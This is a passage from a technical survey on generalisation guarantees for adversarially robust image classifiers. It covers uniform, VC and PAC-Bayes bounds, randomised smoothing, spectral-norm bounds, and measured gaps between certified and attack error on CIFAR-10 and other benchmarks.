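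More layers make the bound worse because the bound contains the product of the layers' spectral norms. If each of ten layers has a spectral norm of 2, the product is 1,024. Keeping every layer's norm at 1 makes the product 1, but the bound's other factors remain.

*Impact of Positional Encoding* (He and Xing, 2026) extends such bounds to a single-layer transformer that predicts a number from examples in its input. The bound is larger when the network also learns an encoding of each example's position, and the difference is greater under attack. The analysis assumes Gaussian inputs and noiseless linear data, so it does not apply to the certified image classifiers discussed here.

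### Can any uniform bound explain generalisation?

These bounds may have a more basic problem than large constants. In 2019, Vaishnavh Nagarajan and Zico Kolter argued that uniform convergence can fail even if the class contains only the classifiers that training is likely to produce. A small linear example in the spirit of theirs shows why.

Suppose each input has one useful coordinate, equal to 0.05 times its label, and a million noise coordinates that form a random vector of length 1. With 100 training examples, let w be the sum of yᵢxᵢ, which is one gradient step on the hinge loss from zero. On a new input, the useful coordinate contributes 100 × 0.05², or 0.25, to the margin. The noise contributes about ±0.01, because random vectors in so many dimensions are nearly perpendicular. The classifier is therefore almost never wrong on new inputs.

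Reversing the noise in every training example, while keeping the useful coordinate and the label, gives a new sample that is exactly as likely as the old one. But w contains each original noise vector, so on the reversed examples the noise contributes about −1 and every margin is about −0.75. The same classifier therefore has 100% error on a typical sample, even though its population error is almost zero.

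For nearly every sample, the classifier trained on its reversed copy gets the whole sample wrong. A Rademacher bound limits the generalisation gap in both directions, because reversing all the signs leaves the complexity unchanged. The bound must therefore allow for a gap of almost 1, even though the classifier that training produces generalises almost perfectly.

Certificates do not remove the difficulty. In this example ‖w‖₂ is about 11.2, so a typical new input is about 0.022 from the decision boundary. At a radius of 0.01, nearly every new input can be certified, but every reversed example is still a certified error. Excellent certified performance on the population therefore does not guarantee a useful uniform bound, although the argument does not show that uniform bounds fail for every network.

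### What finite VC dimension guarantees

In VC theory, the question is whether any learning method can find a robust classifier from enough data. Without an adversary, minimising the training error over a class of finite VC dimension is enough. With an adversary, every such class is still robustly learnable, but sometimes only by a method whose output lies outside the class. Omar Montasser, Hanneke and Nathan Srebro proved this in 2019, as Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026) recount in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*.

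A class of classifiers can have VC dimension 1 and still produce any pattern of robust errors. Suppose the correct label of every input is "positive" and the perturbation sets do not overlap. For each collection A of inputs, the class contains one classifier that outputs "negative" at a single point in the perturbation set of each input in A and "positive" everywhere else. No two classifiers share a negative point, so the class cannot give two points all four combinations of labels, and its VC dimension is 1. But the classifier for A makes robust errors on exactly the inputs in A. A classifier with no robust errors on the training sample may therefore have one on every input outside the sample.

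A majority vote among any three different classifiers is right everywhere, because at most one classifier is wrong at any point. This solves the problem, although the vote need not belong to the class. Montasser and colleagues proved that for some class of VC dimension 1 and some perturbation sets, no method that must output a classifier from the class can succeed.

Their learning method could need a number of examples exponential in the VC dimension. Hanneke and Shaeiri removed this cost. For any class of VC dimension v and any perturbation sets, they give a method whose robust error exceeds the best in the class by at most η, with probability at least 1 − δ, from a number of examples proportional to

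(v + ln(1/δ))/η².

If some classifier in the class has no robust error, η replaces η². Both rates match those of learning without an adversary, up to constant factors. Concurrent work reached the second result slightly earlier with a different technique.

When a perfect robust classifier exists, the core of the method is a majority vote over classifiers, one trained on each subset of the training sample to have no robust errors on that subset. If a classifier is wrong somewhere near each of r particular examples, its subset must omit all r, and at most a fraction 2^(−r) of subsets do. The VC dimension v limits how many different error patterns the class can produce, so errors cannot add up across many rare patterns. Hanneke and Shaeiri use this to show that leaving out each example in turn and testing the vote on it gives robust errors on at most 60v examples.

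This theorem gives little information about a given trained network. The method must find the exact minimum of the robust training error on every subset of the training data, which is hard for neural networks, and 50,000 examples have 2^50,000 subsets. The final classifier is a vote rather than a single network from the class. The limit of 60v errors is informative only if the sample has more than 60v examples, and the VC dimension v of a network usually grows with its number of weights. For v = 100,000, the sample would need more than 6 million examples.

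The claim that robust learning needs no more training data than standard learning is about the worst case over all distributions. Robust learning can still need much more data on particular distributions, and Hanneke and Shaeiri cite an earlier proof of such a case. The claim is also compatible with the lower bound of Yin and colleagues, which applies to the complexity of one class and not to every learning method.

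### Building the sampling error into the loss

Another way to get a guarantee for all parameters is to increase the training loss enough to cover the difference between the sample and the population. *Certified Robust Neural Networks* (Bennouna, Lucas and Van Parys, 2023) does this by using the largest expected loss over all distributions close to the training data. To reach these distributions, an adversary first perturbs each example, and the distribution then shifts by at most r in Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one distribution differs from another.

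For example, suppose 30% of the perturbed training examples have a loss of 1 and the rest have a loss of 0. With r = 0.05, the largest expected loss is about 0.455 instead of 0.30, because the shift can give more weight to the examples with a loss of 1.

Bennouna and colleagues prove that, for n training examples, this loss is at least the population loss under attack for all parameters at once, with probability at least 1 − e^(−rn + O(1)), provided the actual attack stays strictly inside the perturbation set used for training. The O(1) term does not grow with n or with the number of weights, but it depends on the size of the input space, so it could be large for high-dimensional images.

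The theorem assumes the exact worst-case loss for each example. Bennouna and colleagues instead use a projected gradient attack, which can underestimate that loss, so the theorem's guarantee does not cover the training loss they compute. A certified loss would restore the guarantee. The weights in the calculation are never negative, so replacing each example's loss with an upper bound cannot lower the total. The calculation also needs the largest possible loss on any input, which is 1 for the capped hinge.

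On CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, their final network had a 49.6% test error under attack, compared with 53.9% for ordinary adversarial training. But adversarial training had reached 46.8% at its best point, before further training raised the error. These errors were measured under attack and are not certified, despite the word "certified" in the paper's title.

### Certifying the training procedure

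Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker instead certify stability, which is how little replacing a training example changes the learned network's loss. Their method uses interval arithmetic similar to that of certified training to compute a set containing every parameter vector that training could reach after a given number of replacements. It then bounds how much the loss can vary over this set. If the loss cannot change much, the network cannot depend heavily on any one example, which limits the generalisation gap.

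The stability of training on one observed dataset does not determine its stability on others, so the analysis also bounds how fast stability can worsen as more examples change. The final guarantee multiplies the resulting stability value by a correction factor, which is about 5.2 with the default setting and 99% confidence.

The result bounds the expected gap, averaged over training sets drawn from the same distribution, not the gap of a particular network. The experiments measure ordinary loss on unperturbed inputs, so the bounds do not cover robustness. In principle, one could bound the expected gap of the certified hinge loss instead, but this would require bounding the certificate over every set of weights that training could reach. The parameter sets already become loose for deeper networks and longer training. The experiments cover small networks and classification layers added to pretrained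 models.

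## What do PAC-Bayes bounds say about robust classifiers?

The uniform bounds in the previous section depend on the flexibility of a whole class of classifiers. A PAC-Bayes bound depends instead on how far training moves the weights from a starting point chosen in advance, so it can be informative even for networks with millions of weights. But the bound applies to a randomised classifier, and extending it to an ordinary network is difficult.

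### Prior, posterior and divergence

The prior P is a probability distribution over weights, chosen without using the examples that the bound is computed on. The posterior Q is the distribution that training produces, often a Gaussian centred on the trained weights. A Gibbs classifier draws fresh weights from Q for each prediction, and its risk is the average risk of networks drawn from Q.

The distance between the two is the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(Q‖P), which is the average of ln(Q(w)/P(w)) over weights w drawn from Q. Its unit is the nat. If P and Q are Gaussians with centres w₀ and w and the same standard deviation σ_w in every coordinate, then

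KL(Q‖P) = ‖w − w₀‖²/(2σ_w²).

For a network with 4.8 million weights, the divergence is about 3,000 nats if training moves each weight by 1/28 of σ_w, and 2.4 million nats if it moves each weight by a full σ_w. For a single network without noise, σ_w is zero in Q and the divergence from a Gaussian prior is infinite, which is why the theory requires a distribution over networks.

The same divergence compares two error rates a and b:

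kl(a, b) = a·ln(a/b) + (1 − a)·ln((1 − a)/(1 − b)).

For any loss between 0 and 1 and n independent examples, the PAC-Bayes-kl bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ for every posterior Q at once:

kl(training risk, population risk) ≤ (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ))/n.

The largest population risk that satisfies this inequality is the bound. Suppose the empirical certified risk is 0.10, the divergence is 3,000 nats, n = 60,000 and δ = 0.01. The right-hand side is (3,000 + 10.8)/60,000, or 0.0502, and the population certified risk is at most 0.22. Other values give:

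| Divergence in nats | Training risk 0 | Training risk 0.10 | Training risk 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0002 | 0.106 | 0.309 |
| 3,000 | 0.049 | 0.220 | 0.455 |
| 30,000 | 0.394 | 0.575 | 0.771 |

The formula returns exactly 1 only when the training risk is 1, so a bound can be non-vacuous and still be almost uninformative. For example, with ten equally common classes, a bound of 0.9 guarantees no lower error than random guessing.

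The two terms come from different steps of the proof. For one fixed network, the average of e^(n·kl(training risk, population risk)) over training samples is at most 2√n. Because P does not depend on the sample, the same limit holds after also averaging over networks drawn from P. By Markov's inequality, the average over P exceeds 2√n/δ for at most a fraction δ of samples. Switching from P to Q adds the divergence, because the average of any function F under Q is at most KL(Q‖P) plus the logarithm of the average of e^F under P. Setting F to n·kl(training risk, population risk) and using the convexity of kl gives the bound.

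A finite list of classifiers is a special case. If P gives each of 1,000 classifiers the same probability and Q puts all its probability on one of them, the divergence is ln 1,000, or about 6.9. This has the same effect as dividing δ by 1,000.

The argument works for any loss between 0 and 1. The certified zero-one loss already qualifies, but a certified hinge loss needs a cap or a limit on the scores. The argument also works for the exact adversarial loss, with the same right-hand side. The adversary affects a PAC-Bayes bound only through the training risk and the posterior that training selects, whereas it can increase the complexity term in a Rademacher bound.

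### What a learned prior costs

A randomly initialised network is usually far from a good one, so a prior centred on it gives a large divergence. A common remedy is to train the prior's centre on some of the data and compute the bound only on the rest, because the proof requires the prior to be independent of the sample used in the bound.

In the worked example, using half of the 60,000 examples for the prior would raise the bound from 0.22 to 0.28 if the divergence stayed at 3,000. The split is worthwhile if it lowers the divergence below about 1,500 without raising the training risk.

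Data kept out of the prior's training is also a held-out set for the prior. If we skip the second stage and set Q = P, the divergence is zero and the PAC-Bayes bound becomes a held-out bound on the prior's Gibbs classifier. With 15,000 remaining examples and a certified error of 0.40, this bound is about 0.42. If a second stage of training adds 1,000 nats to the divergence, it must reduce the certified error to about 0.24 to give the same bound. The second stage may still be worthwhile because it uses the remaining data to improve the classifier, but we need to compare it with Q = P to tell.

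### A bound for smoothed networks

Mustafa and colleagues combine this theorem with randomised smoothing. Their classifier draws weights from Q, then takes a majority vote over noisy copies of the input, using the same weights for every copy. The vote therefore averages out the input noise but not the noise in the weights. For each draw of weights, they count an error if the vote is wrong or its certified radius is below R, the required ℓ2 radius.

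The proof first replaces adversarial risk with this certified risk, using the transfer argument given earlier, and then applies the PAC-Bayes-kl bound to the certified risk. An earlier workshop version by Mustafa, Liznerski and colleagues (2023), *Non-vacuous PAC-Bayes bounds for Models under Adversarial Corruptions*, first applied the PAC-Bayes bound to the adversarial loss and then replaced the adversarial training risk with the certified one. Both proofs give the same final number because the divergence term does not depend on the loss, but the newer proof also bounds the population certified risk.

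Nobody can compute the certified training risk exactly, since it averages over all weights in Q and over all input noise. Mustafa and colleagues estimate it from m = 300 draws of weights. For each draw and each training example, they use 100 noisy copies to choose a class and 10,000 more to find a lower confidence limit on that class's probability. Three corrections turn the observed error rate into a valid bound:

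1. Each certificate can be wrong with probability up to α = 0.001, so they add 0.001 to the observed error rate.
2. The share of wrong certificates can exceed α by chance. Bernstein's inequality limits this excess, which is below 0.0001 here because there are millions of certificates.
3. The 300 draws may be better than average for Q. A second kl inequality, with ln(2/δ′)/m on the right, accounts for this.

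The third correction can be large. With δ′ = 0.01, it raises an error of 0.101 to 0.167, and the final bound in the worked example becomes 0.30 instead of 0.22. With 10,000 draws, the error would rise only to 0.111, but the computation would take 33 times as long. The main text of the paper omits α and prints n, the number of training examples, where the appendix has m, the number of weight draws. The appendix version is the one to use because the uncertainty comes from the number of draws. Dividing by n would make the correction almost disappear.

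Each of the three confidence statements can fail with probability 0.01, so the final guarantee holds with probability at least 0.97. With 15,000 images, the procedure as described takes about 45 billion runs of the network. Mustafa and colleagues list this amount of computation as a limitation, though they observed that the average error settles quickly. They also list the restriction to stochastic networks and ℓ2 perturbations.

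### Training for the bound

Minimising the kl bound directly is inconvenient because it has no closed form. With c for its right-hand side, Mustafa and colleagues use the upper bound

(√(training risk + c/2) + √(c/2))².

In the worked example this equals 0.26, slightly above the exact 0.22. Training uses cross-entropy, not a hinge loss, in place of the zero-one error. For each batch, it draws one set of weights, averages the network's output over four noisy copies of each image and runs a ten-step projected gradient attack on that average. It then minimises the loss at the attacked images, with a weight of 0.1 on the divergence.

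This objective is not an upper bound on the certified risk, because the attack may miss the worst point, four copies give little information about the vote, and the divergence has a reduced weight. The theorem covers every Q, however training found it, so the final guarantee still holds, and a poor objective can only lead to a Q with a worse bound.

Mustafa and colleagues used a small convolutional network with 4.8 million weights for MNIST and a 16-layer network with 41 million for CIFAR-10. They built the prior from half of the MNIST training data and 70% of the CIFAR-10 training data. They report non-vacuous bounds for both networks, only slightly above the certified error on held-out data. The difference between the bound and the training certificate was similar for the two, although the CIFAR-10 network had more than eight times as many weights. The formula for the divergence predicts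 this if training stays close to the prior.

Reducing the noise level σ from 0.5 to 0.25 improved the bounds against weak attacks, but they collapsed once the radius R reached 0.7. This is at least partly because finite sampling limits the certified radius. With 10,000 noisy copies, the largest radius that can be certified is 0.80 at σ = 0.25 and 1.60 at σ = 0.5. Beyond that radius, every input counts as an error whatever the network does. The paper standardises the images before training, so its radii may not be directly comparable with radii on pixels scaled from 0 to 1.

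Adding attacks to training improved the certificates without noticeably widening the generalisation gap. Mustafa and colleagues had expected a larger gap because the task was harder. However, training against stronger attacks gave worse bounds at radii below 0.2.

Learning the prior substantially reduced the gap on MNIST and improved the training certificates. On CIFAR-10, posteriors trained from a data-independent prior did no better than random guessing. However, the learned prior's training error often fell almost to zero while the posterior's stayed near 50%. Training the prior with 20% dropout gave the best results. Removing the divergence penalty lowered the posterior's training error but made the bounds vacuous.

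### Why noisy weights make robustness harder

To explain why they smooth the input as well, Mustafa and colleagues analyse a linear classifier with Gaussian noise in its weights. They use a hinge with its target at zero. Against an ℓ2 adversary, its worst-case loss is

max(0, ε‖w‖ − y(w·x)).

Adding zero-mean noise with standard deviation σ_w to w leaves the average clean margin unchanged but raises the average squared norm from ‖w‖² to ‖w‖² + d·σ_w², where d is the number of dimensions. For a CIFAR-10 image, d = 3,072. If ‖w‖ = 1 and σ_w = 0.1, the typical norm rises to about 5.6, so the adversary can reduce the margin about 5.6 times as much as before.

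The norm and the hinge are both convex, so by Jensen's inequality the worst-case hinge loss, averaged over noise in the weights, is at least the loss at the mean weights. Mustafa and colleagues also give an explicit lower bound on the increase for d ≥ 6. Their published constant is positive only for d ≥ 16, but the Jensen inequality does not depend on it.

The result applies to the hinge loss, but not to every individual error. If the mean weights misclassify an input slightly, some noisy weights may classify it correctly, so the Gibbs error there can be below 1. In high dimensions, the growth of the norm is hard to avoid. Input smoothing counters it because the noise level σ alone limits how fast the transformed vote probability can change, whatever the weights are.

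In an experiment on CIFAR-10, the certified error of smoothed networks was lower than the error of unsmoothed deterministic networks under a projected gradient attack. Certified error is an upper bound on adversarial error and error under attack is a lower bound, so the comparison is strong evidence for smoothing. It does not measure the harm from weight noise, since the unsmoothed networks had none. Networks trained on clean images without noise gave poor certificates when smoothed afterwards, so smoothing also had to be part of training.

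### Bounds for sampled perturbations

Viallard and colleagues bound two risks for perturbations drawn from a chosen distribution. The averaged risk is the chance of an error under a single draw, and the averaged-max risk is their name for the risk over several draws described earlier.

For the averaged risk, the PAC-Bayes bound depends on the number of original examples but not on the number of perturbations drawn for each. A hundred perturbed copies of one photograph all depend on that photograph, so they do not count as a hundred examples. For the averaged-max risk, one version of the bound has an extra term for disagreement between the voters about which perturbation is worst. This term is small when one perturbation fools most of the voters.

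Viallard and colleagues tested weighted votes over decision trees on pairs of classes, such as the digits 1 and 7. They used about 7,000 images to build the trees and the prior, and 5,000 others to learn the weights and compute the bound. To generate perturbations, they attacked the prior vote once, then added 100 samples of small uniform noise to the resulting perturbation. The results below are for projected gradient descent attacks of ℓ2 size 1 on trees with outputs rounded to −1 or +1. The last two columns refer to the averaged risk.

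| Defence during training | Error under a standard attack | Averaged risk on test data | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.245 | 0.263 | 0.577 |
| Uniform noise | 0.151 | 0.151 | 0.355 |
| Attack plus noise | 0.028 | 0.021 | 0.065 |

For the last defence, the averaged-max risk was 0.025 and its bound was 0.143. Without rounding, the measured risk was almost the same, but the disagreement term raised the bound to 1.389, which is vacuous.

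All the bounds in the table are informative, but 0.065 is not a limit on adversarial risk, because the attack targets the prior vote and an adversary who attacks the learned vote may find other perturbations. The error under a standard attack is 0.028, which is below 0.065, but a stronger attack could raise the error above 0.065 without contradicting the theorem.

### Which classifier does the guarantee cover?

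A PAC-Bayes bound covers the Gibbs classifier, but someone who has trained Q could deploy any of four classifiers:

| Classifier | What follows from a bound of 0.22 on Gibbs adversarial risk |
|---|---|
| Fresh weights for each prediction | adversarial risk at most 0.22 |
| One draw of weights, kept for good | risk at least 0.44 for at most half of all draws |
| Majority vote over Q | adversarial risk at most 0.44 |
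| Network with the mean weights | nothing without a further argument |

The second row follows from Markov's inequality. The third needs a proof. Let the adversary see the drawn weights before choosing a perturbation, as in the risk that Mustafa and colleagues bound. Suppose the majority vote is wrong at some point x′ in B(x). The true class then receives at most half of the votes, since another class receives at least as many. So with probability at least 1/2, a network drawn from Q is wrong at x′. Every such network has an adversarial example in B(x), namely x′ itself. Therefore, at each input,

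adversarial error of the vote ≤ 2 × probability that a drawn network has an adversarial example.

Averaging over inputs gives the factor of two. The same proof works if the adversary must choose x′ before the weights are drawn, because one x′ fools at least half the networks. That version can give a smaller bound, since the weaker adversary causes a smaller Gibbs risk. Viallard and colleagues prove the same factor for their sampled risks.

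The vote can also do much better than the Gibbs classifier. If 40% of the networks are wrong at every point, the vote is always right, but the Gibbs risk is at least 0.4. The factor of two can hardly be improved, because if 51% of the networks are wrong at the same point in each perturbation set and the rest are right everywhere, the vote's adversarial error is 1 and the Gibbs risk is 0.51.

The network with the mean weights can behave differently from networks drawn from Q, because averaging weights is not the same as averaging predictions. Suppose the margin on every input is w² − 0.0001, where the single weight w is drawn from a standard normal distribution Q. A drawn network is wrong only if w lies between −0.01 and 0.01, which has a probability of 0.8%. The mean weight is zero, so the mean-weight network is wrong on every input.

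### Spectral-norm bounds for a single network

A bound for the mean-weight network requires a limit on how much weight noise changes the margins. Behnam Neyshabur and others introduced the following argument for clean risk. Suppose that, with probability at least 1/2, the noise changes every margin by less than γ/2. Restricting Q to these draws roughly doubles the divergence at most. If the mean-weight network is wrong at an input, each remaining network has a margin below γ/2 there. If one of them has a margin of at most γ/2 on a training example, the mean-weight network's margin there is at most γ. The PAC-Bayes bound for the noisy networks therefore gives a bound for the mean-weight network, with γ as the target margin on the training data.

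Changing a network's weights also changes the worst adversarial perturbation. *PAC-Bayesian Spectrally-Normalized Bounds for Adversarially Robust Generalization* (Xiao, Sun and Luo, 2023) describes an earlier bound by Farzan Farnia, Jesse Zhang and David Tse, which compares two networks' outputs, each at that network's own adversarial example. Two nearly identical networks can have adversarial examples far apart, so the earlier bound assumes that the gradient of the loss with respect to the input has length at least κ everywhere near the data. The bound grows without limit as κ approaches zero. It also covers only particular attacks, such as a single gradient step, not the worst perturbation.

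Xiao and colleagues avoid the assumption by comparing worst-case margins instead of outputs. Suppose changing the weights alters the margin by at most η at every point of B(x). At the point where the original network has its smallest margin, the changed network's margin is at most η higher, so its worst-case margin is at most η above the original's. The same argument with the networks swapped shows that it is at most η below. The worst-case margin is therefore as stable under weight changes as the clean margin, except that the norm of the inputs can be larger by up to ε.

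For a ReLU network with ℓ layers, at most h units per layer and inputs of length at most r, they prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

adversarial risk ≤ share of training examples with worst-case margin at most γ + K·√(((r + ε)²·ℓ²·h·ln(ℓh)·Φ + ln(ℓn/δ))/(γ²n)),

where K is a constant. The spectral complexity Φ is the product of the layers' squared spectral norms, multiplied by the sum over layers of the squared Frobenius norm divided by the squared spectral norm. Setting ε to zero gives the clean bound by Neyshabur and colleagues. For an ℓ∞ adversary, the factor r + ε uses ℓ∞ lengths and is multiplied by the square root of the input dimension, about 55 for CIFAR-10.

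As in the earlier bounds, certified margins can replace the exact worst-case margins in the first term, but an attack's margins cannot.

Xiao and colleagues evaluated the formula on VGG-19, an image classifier with 19 layers, after ordinary and adversarial training:

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean generalisation gap | 1.13% | 9.21% | 23.61% |
| Bound on the clean gap | 1.33 × 10⁴ | 1.34 × 10⁹ | 3.41 × 10¹¹ |
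| Robust generalisation gap | 9.67% | 51.41% | 78.82% |
| Bound on the robust gap | 3.23 × 10⁴ | 5.97 × 10¹⁰ | 1.66 × 10¹³ |

On CIFAR-10 the bound is 5.97 × 10¹⁰, while the measured gap is 0.5141. The bound is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of training examples, so bringing it down to 1 would take about 10²⁶ examples.

Xiao and colleagues draw a more limited conclusion. Because the clean and robust formulas are nearly the same, they argue that the extra terms in earlier robust bounds came from how the bounds were derived and do not explain why robust generalisation is worse. They suggest that adversarial training produces networks with a larger spectral complexity relative to their margins. The table is consistent with this, since the gap and the bound are both larger for harder datasets and for adversarial training. But the bound overestimates the gap by a factor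 of 10¹¹, so it can hardly establish the cause, and other properties of the networks may change in the same direction.

These bounds are large because the proof requires a noise level σ_w small enough that no margin moves by more than γ/2, even in the worst case. For ten layers with spectral norm 1, 500 units per layer, γ = 1 and r + ε = 1, the proof sets σ_w to about 0.00003. If the squared weights add up to 100, the divergence from a prior centred at zero is then about 4 × 10¹⁰ nats, or nearly 900,000 nats for each of 50,000 examples.

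By contrast, Mustafa and colleagues used a CIFAR-10 prior with a variance of about 0.01 per weight, or a standard deviation of 0.1. They can use this much noise because they keep it in the final classifier, so they only need the noisy networks to perform well on average. They suggest that this averaging over weights may be the main reason bounds for stochastic networks can be non-vacuous.

### Votes over both weights and inputs

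Jin, Yi and Huang (2025), in *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier*, study a deterministic alternative for problems with two classes. Their classifier takes one majority vote over both noisy weights and noisy inputs. They derive a spectral-norm bound on its clean risk and add a certified radius for each input:

R(x) = σ·√(−2·ln(1 − (√pA − √pB)²)),

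where pA and pB are the probabilities of the leading class and the runner-up. For pA = 0.9, pB = 0.1 and σ = 0.5, this gives a radius of 0.51. The usual smoothing formula gives 0.64, and it also applies here: averaging over weights first leaves a function with values between 0 and 1, which the input noise then smooths.

By their theorem, the generalisation bound holds under any perturbation within the certified radius. This guarantee is weaker than it may sound, because the radius differs between inputs. The vote cannot change within an input's certified radius, so the error there equals the clean error. A correctly classified input with pA = 0.5001 and pB = 0.4999 counts as a success, even though its radius at σ = 0.5 is only 0.0001. A bound on adversarial risk at a fixed larger radius would count this input as an error, as the robust loss of Mustafa and colleagues does.

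The theorem is more useful as a motivation for training. In its formulas, smaller spectral norms reduce the generalisation term and increase the radius, other things being equal. Jin and colleagues therefore penalise correlations between the rows of the product of all weight matrices. They estimate these correlations by removing the network's nonlinear units and measuring its response to Gaussian noise. The penalty increased training time by 0.5% to 3.3%. Certified radii increased modestly on MNIST, Fashion MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, while accuracy stayed high. These are test-set measurements, so they support the penalty but do not test how tight the theorem's bound is.

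### Comparing a network with a surrogate

Another route to a deterministic network is to compare it with a classifier that already has a guarantee. Let f be the network to deploy and g the surrogate, such as a Gibbs classifier with a PAC-Bayes bound. Whenever f is wrong, either g is wrong too or the two disagree, so

clean error of f ≤ clean error of g + probability that f(x) ≠ g(x).

Estimating how often f and g disagree requires fresh inputs but no labels. If g's clean error is at most 5% and they disagree on at most 2% of inputs, f's clean error is at most 7%.

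For adversarial risk, the same reasoning has to apply at every point the adversary can reach:

adversarial risk of f ≤ adversarial risk of g + probability that f and g disagree somewhere in B(x).

A low clean disagreement rate does not guarantee that the last term is small. The networks f and g can agree on every unperturbed photograph while f misclassifies a small region next to each one. Clean disagreement is then 0%, but f has an adversarial risk of 100% even if g is perfectly robust. An attack that searches for disagreement gives only a lower bound on the last term, so the inequality may not hold if that estimate replaces the term.

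A certificate can. Suppose a sound verifier proves that f gives the same answer throughout B(x), without reference to the true label. If f(x) = g(x) and g is right at x, then f is right throughout B(x). Hence

adversarial risk of f ≤ probability that f has no such certificate + probability that f(x) ≠ g(x) + clean error of g.

This requires only a clean guarantee for g. If at most 30% of inputs lack a certificate, f and g disagree on at most 2%, and g has a clean error of at most 5%, then the adversarial risk of f is at most 37%. The first two rates can be estimated from fresh unlabelled inputs, subject to sampling error. When fresh labels are available, certifying f on the labelled inputs is simpler and avoids adding the three terms.

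## How far apart are training, test, certified and attack error in trained networks?

A network's certified error can be higher on new data than on the training sample, and this difference is the certified generalisation gap. Theoretical bounds on this gap are usually too loose to show its size, so researchers measure it on held-out data. Certified error can also exceed the network's true adversarial error, and this difference is the certificate gap. Measuring the certificate gap exactly requires a complete verifier to finish on every input. However, adversarial error lies between attack error and certified error, so certified error minus attack error on the same test set is an upper limit on the certificate gap.

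### Certified and attack error on the same test set

The table gives test errors in per cent for networks with ℓ∞ certificates. The AD-CERT and CC-DIST figures come from the controlled comparison in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, which used the standard attack suite AutoAttack and the verifier α,β-CROWN. The last three rows come from Balauca and colleagues, who used the verifier MN-BAB and smaller networks.

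| Training method | Data and radius | Clean | Attack | Certified | Certified minus attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AD-CERT | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 20.8 | 31.6 | 34.8 | 3.2 |
| CC-DIST | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 19.0 | 30.0 | 40.2 | 10.2 |
| AD-CERT | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 46.5 | 63.5 | 64.4 | 0.9 |
| CC-DIST | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 45.7 | 64.3 | 65.5 | 1.1 |
| AD-CERT | TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 58.6 | 69.3 | 72.3 | 3.0 |
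| CC-DIST | TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 56.2 | 67.3 | 76.4 | 9.1 |
| Intervals alone, 0.3 million weights | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 45.1 | 54.6 | 54.6 | 0.0 |
| MTL-IBP, 1.25 million weights | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 29.4 | 41.0 | 43.6 | 2.7 |
| DeepPoly with smoothing, 1.25 million weights | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 27.4 | 38.8 | 40.7 | 1.9 |

At a radius of 8/255, the certificates are almost exact. AD-CERT's adversarial error on this test set lies between 63.5% and 64.4%, so a perfect verifier would lower the certified error by less than one point, and nearly all of the rest is due to the network. A small gap between certified and attack error does not show that a classifier is good. The network trained on intervals alone has no measurable gap, even though an attack succeeds on more than half of the images.

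At 2/255, CC-DIST has the lower attack error (30.0% against 31.6%) and AD-CERT has the lower certified error (34.8% against 40.2%). Each network's true adversarial error lies between its attack error and its certified error. These ranges overlap, so the measurements do not determine which network is more robust. AD-CERT has the better guarantee, although the comparison used AD-CERT's hyperparameters.

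The certificate gap also depends on how the training loss weights its two terms. On TinyImageNet, reducing the weight of AD-CERT's interval term steadily lowered clean error and attack error. Certified error fell at first, then rose sharply at smaller weights. The temperature had a similar effect in the 1-Lipschitz networks of Béthune and colleagues.

The table omits one frequently cited network, the largest MTL-IBP network at 2/255, because its published figures conflict. Balauca and colleagues list 63.2% as its certified accuracy and 64.4% as its accuracy under attack, while the AD-CERT paper lists 64.4% as its certified accuracy.

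### Certified training against adversarial training

De Bartolomeis, Clarysse and colleagues (2023), in *How robust accuracy suffers from certified training with convex relaxations*, compared certified training with adversarial training, whereas papers on certified training usually compare certified methods with one another. They trained networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet with four certified methods: interval bound propagation (IBP), its faster variant Fast-IBP, CROWN-IBP, and COAP, which is Wong and Kolter's linear relaxation. They then ran AutoAttack on every network, so the comparison is of attack error, not certified error.

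These are their attack errors in per cent, with the best or nearly the best certified method in each setting:

| Data | Perturbation | Adversarial training | Certified training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | ℓ∞, 0.1 | 2.1 | 1.7 (Fast-IBP) |
| MNIST | ℓ∞, 0.3 | 9.5 | 5.8 (Fast-IBP) |
| MNIST | ℓ2, 0.75 | 3.5 | 10.0 (COAP) |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 2/255 | 37.8 | 42.7 (COAP) |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 50.6 | 58.5 (Fast-IBP) |
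| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 69.8 | 67.5 (Fast-IBP) |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 36/255 | 29.8 | 44.7 (COAP) |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 72/255 | 38.6 | 63.0 (COAP) |

Adversarial training had lower attack error in most settings, with a larger advantage for ℓ2 perturbations. It also had much lower clean error on CIFAR-10, such as 19% compared with 45% at an ℓ∞ radius of 4/255. On Tiny ImageNet, the differences reached about 35 percentage points for clean error and 20 for attack error.

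Certified training had lower attack error than adversarial training on MNIST with ℓ∞ perturbations and, narrowly, on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The CIFAR-10 exception may have occurred because the adversarially trained network it was compared with, from De Bartolomeis and colleagues, was weak. The adversarially trained teacher in the AD-CERT paper had an attack error of 58.0% at the same radius, almost 12 points lower than that network, though the architectures differ.

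A lower certified risk therefore need not mean a lower adversarial risk when the networks come from different training methods. An adversarially trained network can have a certified error near 100% and still resist attacks better than a network with a certified error of 40%. Attack errors cannot prove that its adversarial risk is lower, because AutoAttack could miss more adversarial examples on one network than on the other. But AutoAttack would have to miss them on at least 15% of the images for the adversarially trained network to explain the CIFAR-10 result for ℓ2 perturbations of 36/255.

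Certified error is poorly measured for adversarially trained networks. The AD-CERT paper reports a certified accuracy of about zero for its teacher networks because the verifier certified none of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each. If those ten images are a random sample, the result rules out only certified accuracies above 26%, with 95% confidence.

### What widens the difference?

To see what makes certified training do worse, De Bartolomeis and colleagues used data with a known structure, in which each class lies on one of two concentric spheres in ten dimensions. They trained a network with one hidden layer of 100 units on 500 examples, using either COAP or adversarial training, and changed one property of the problem at a time.

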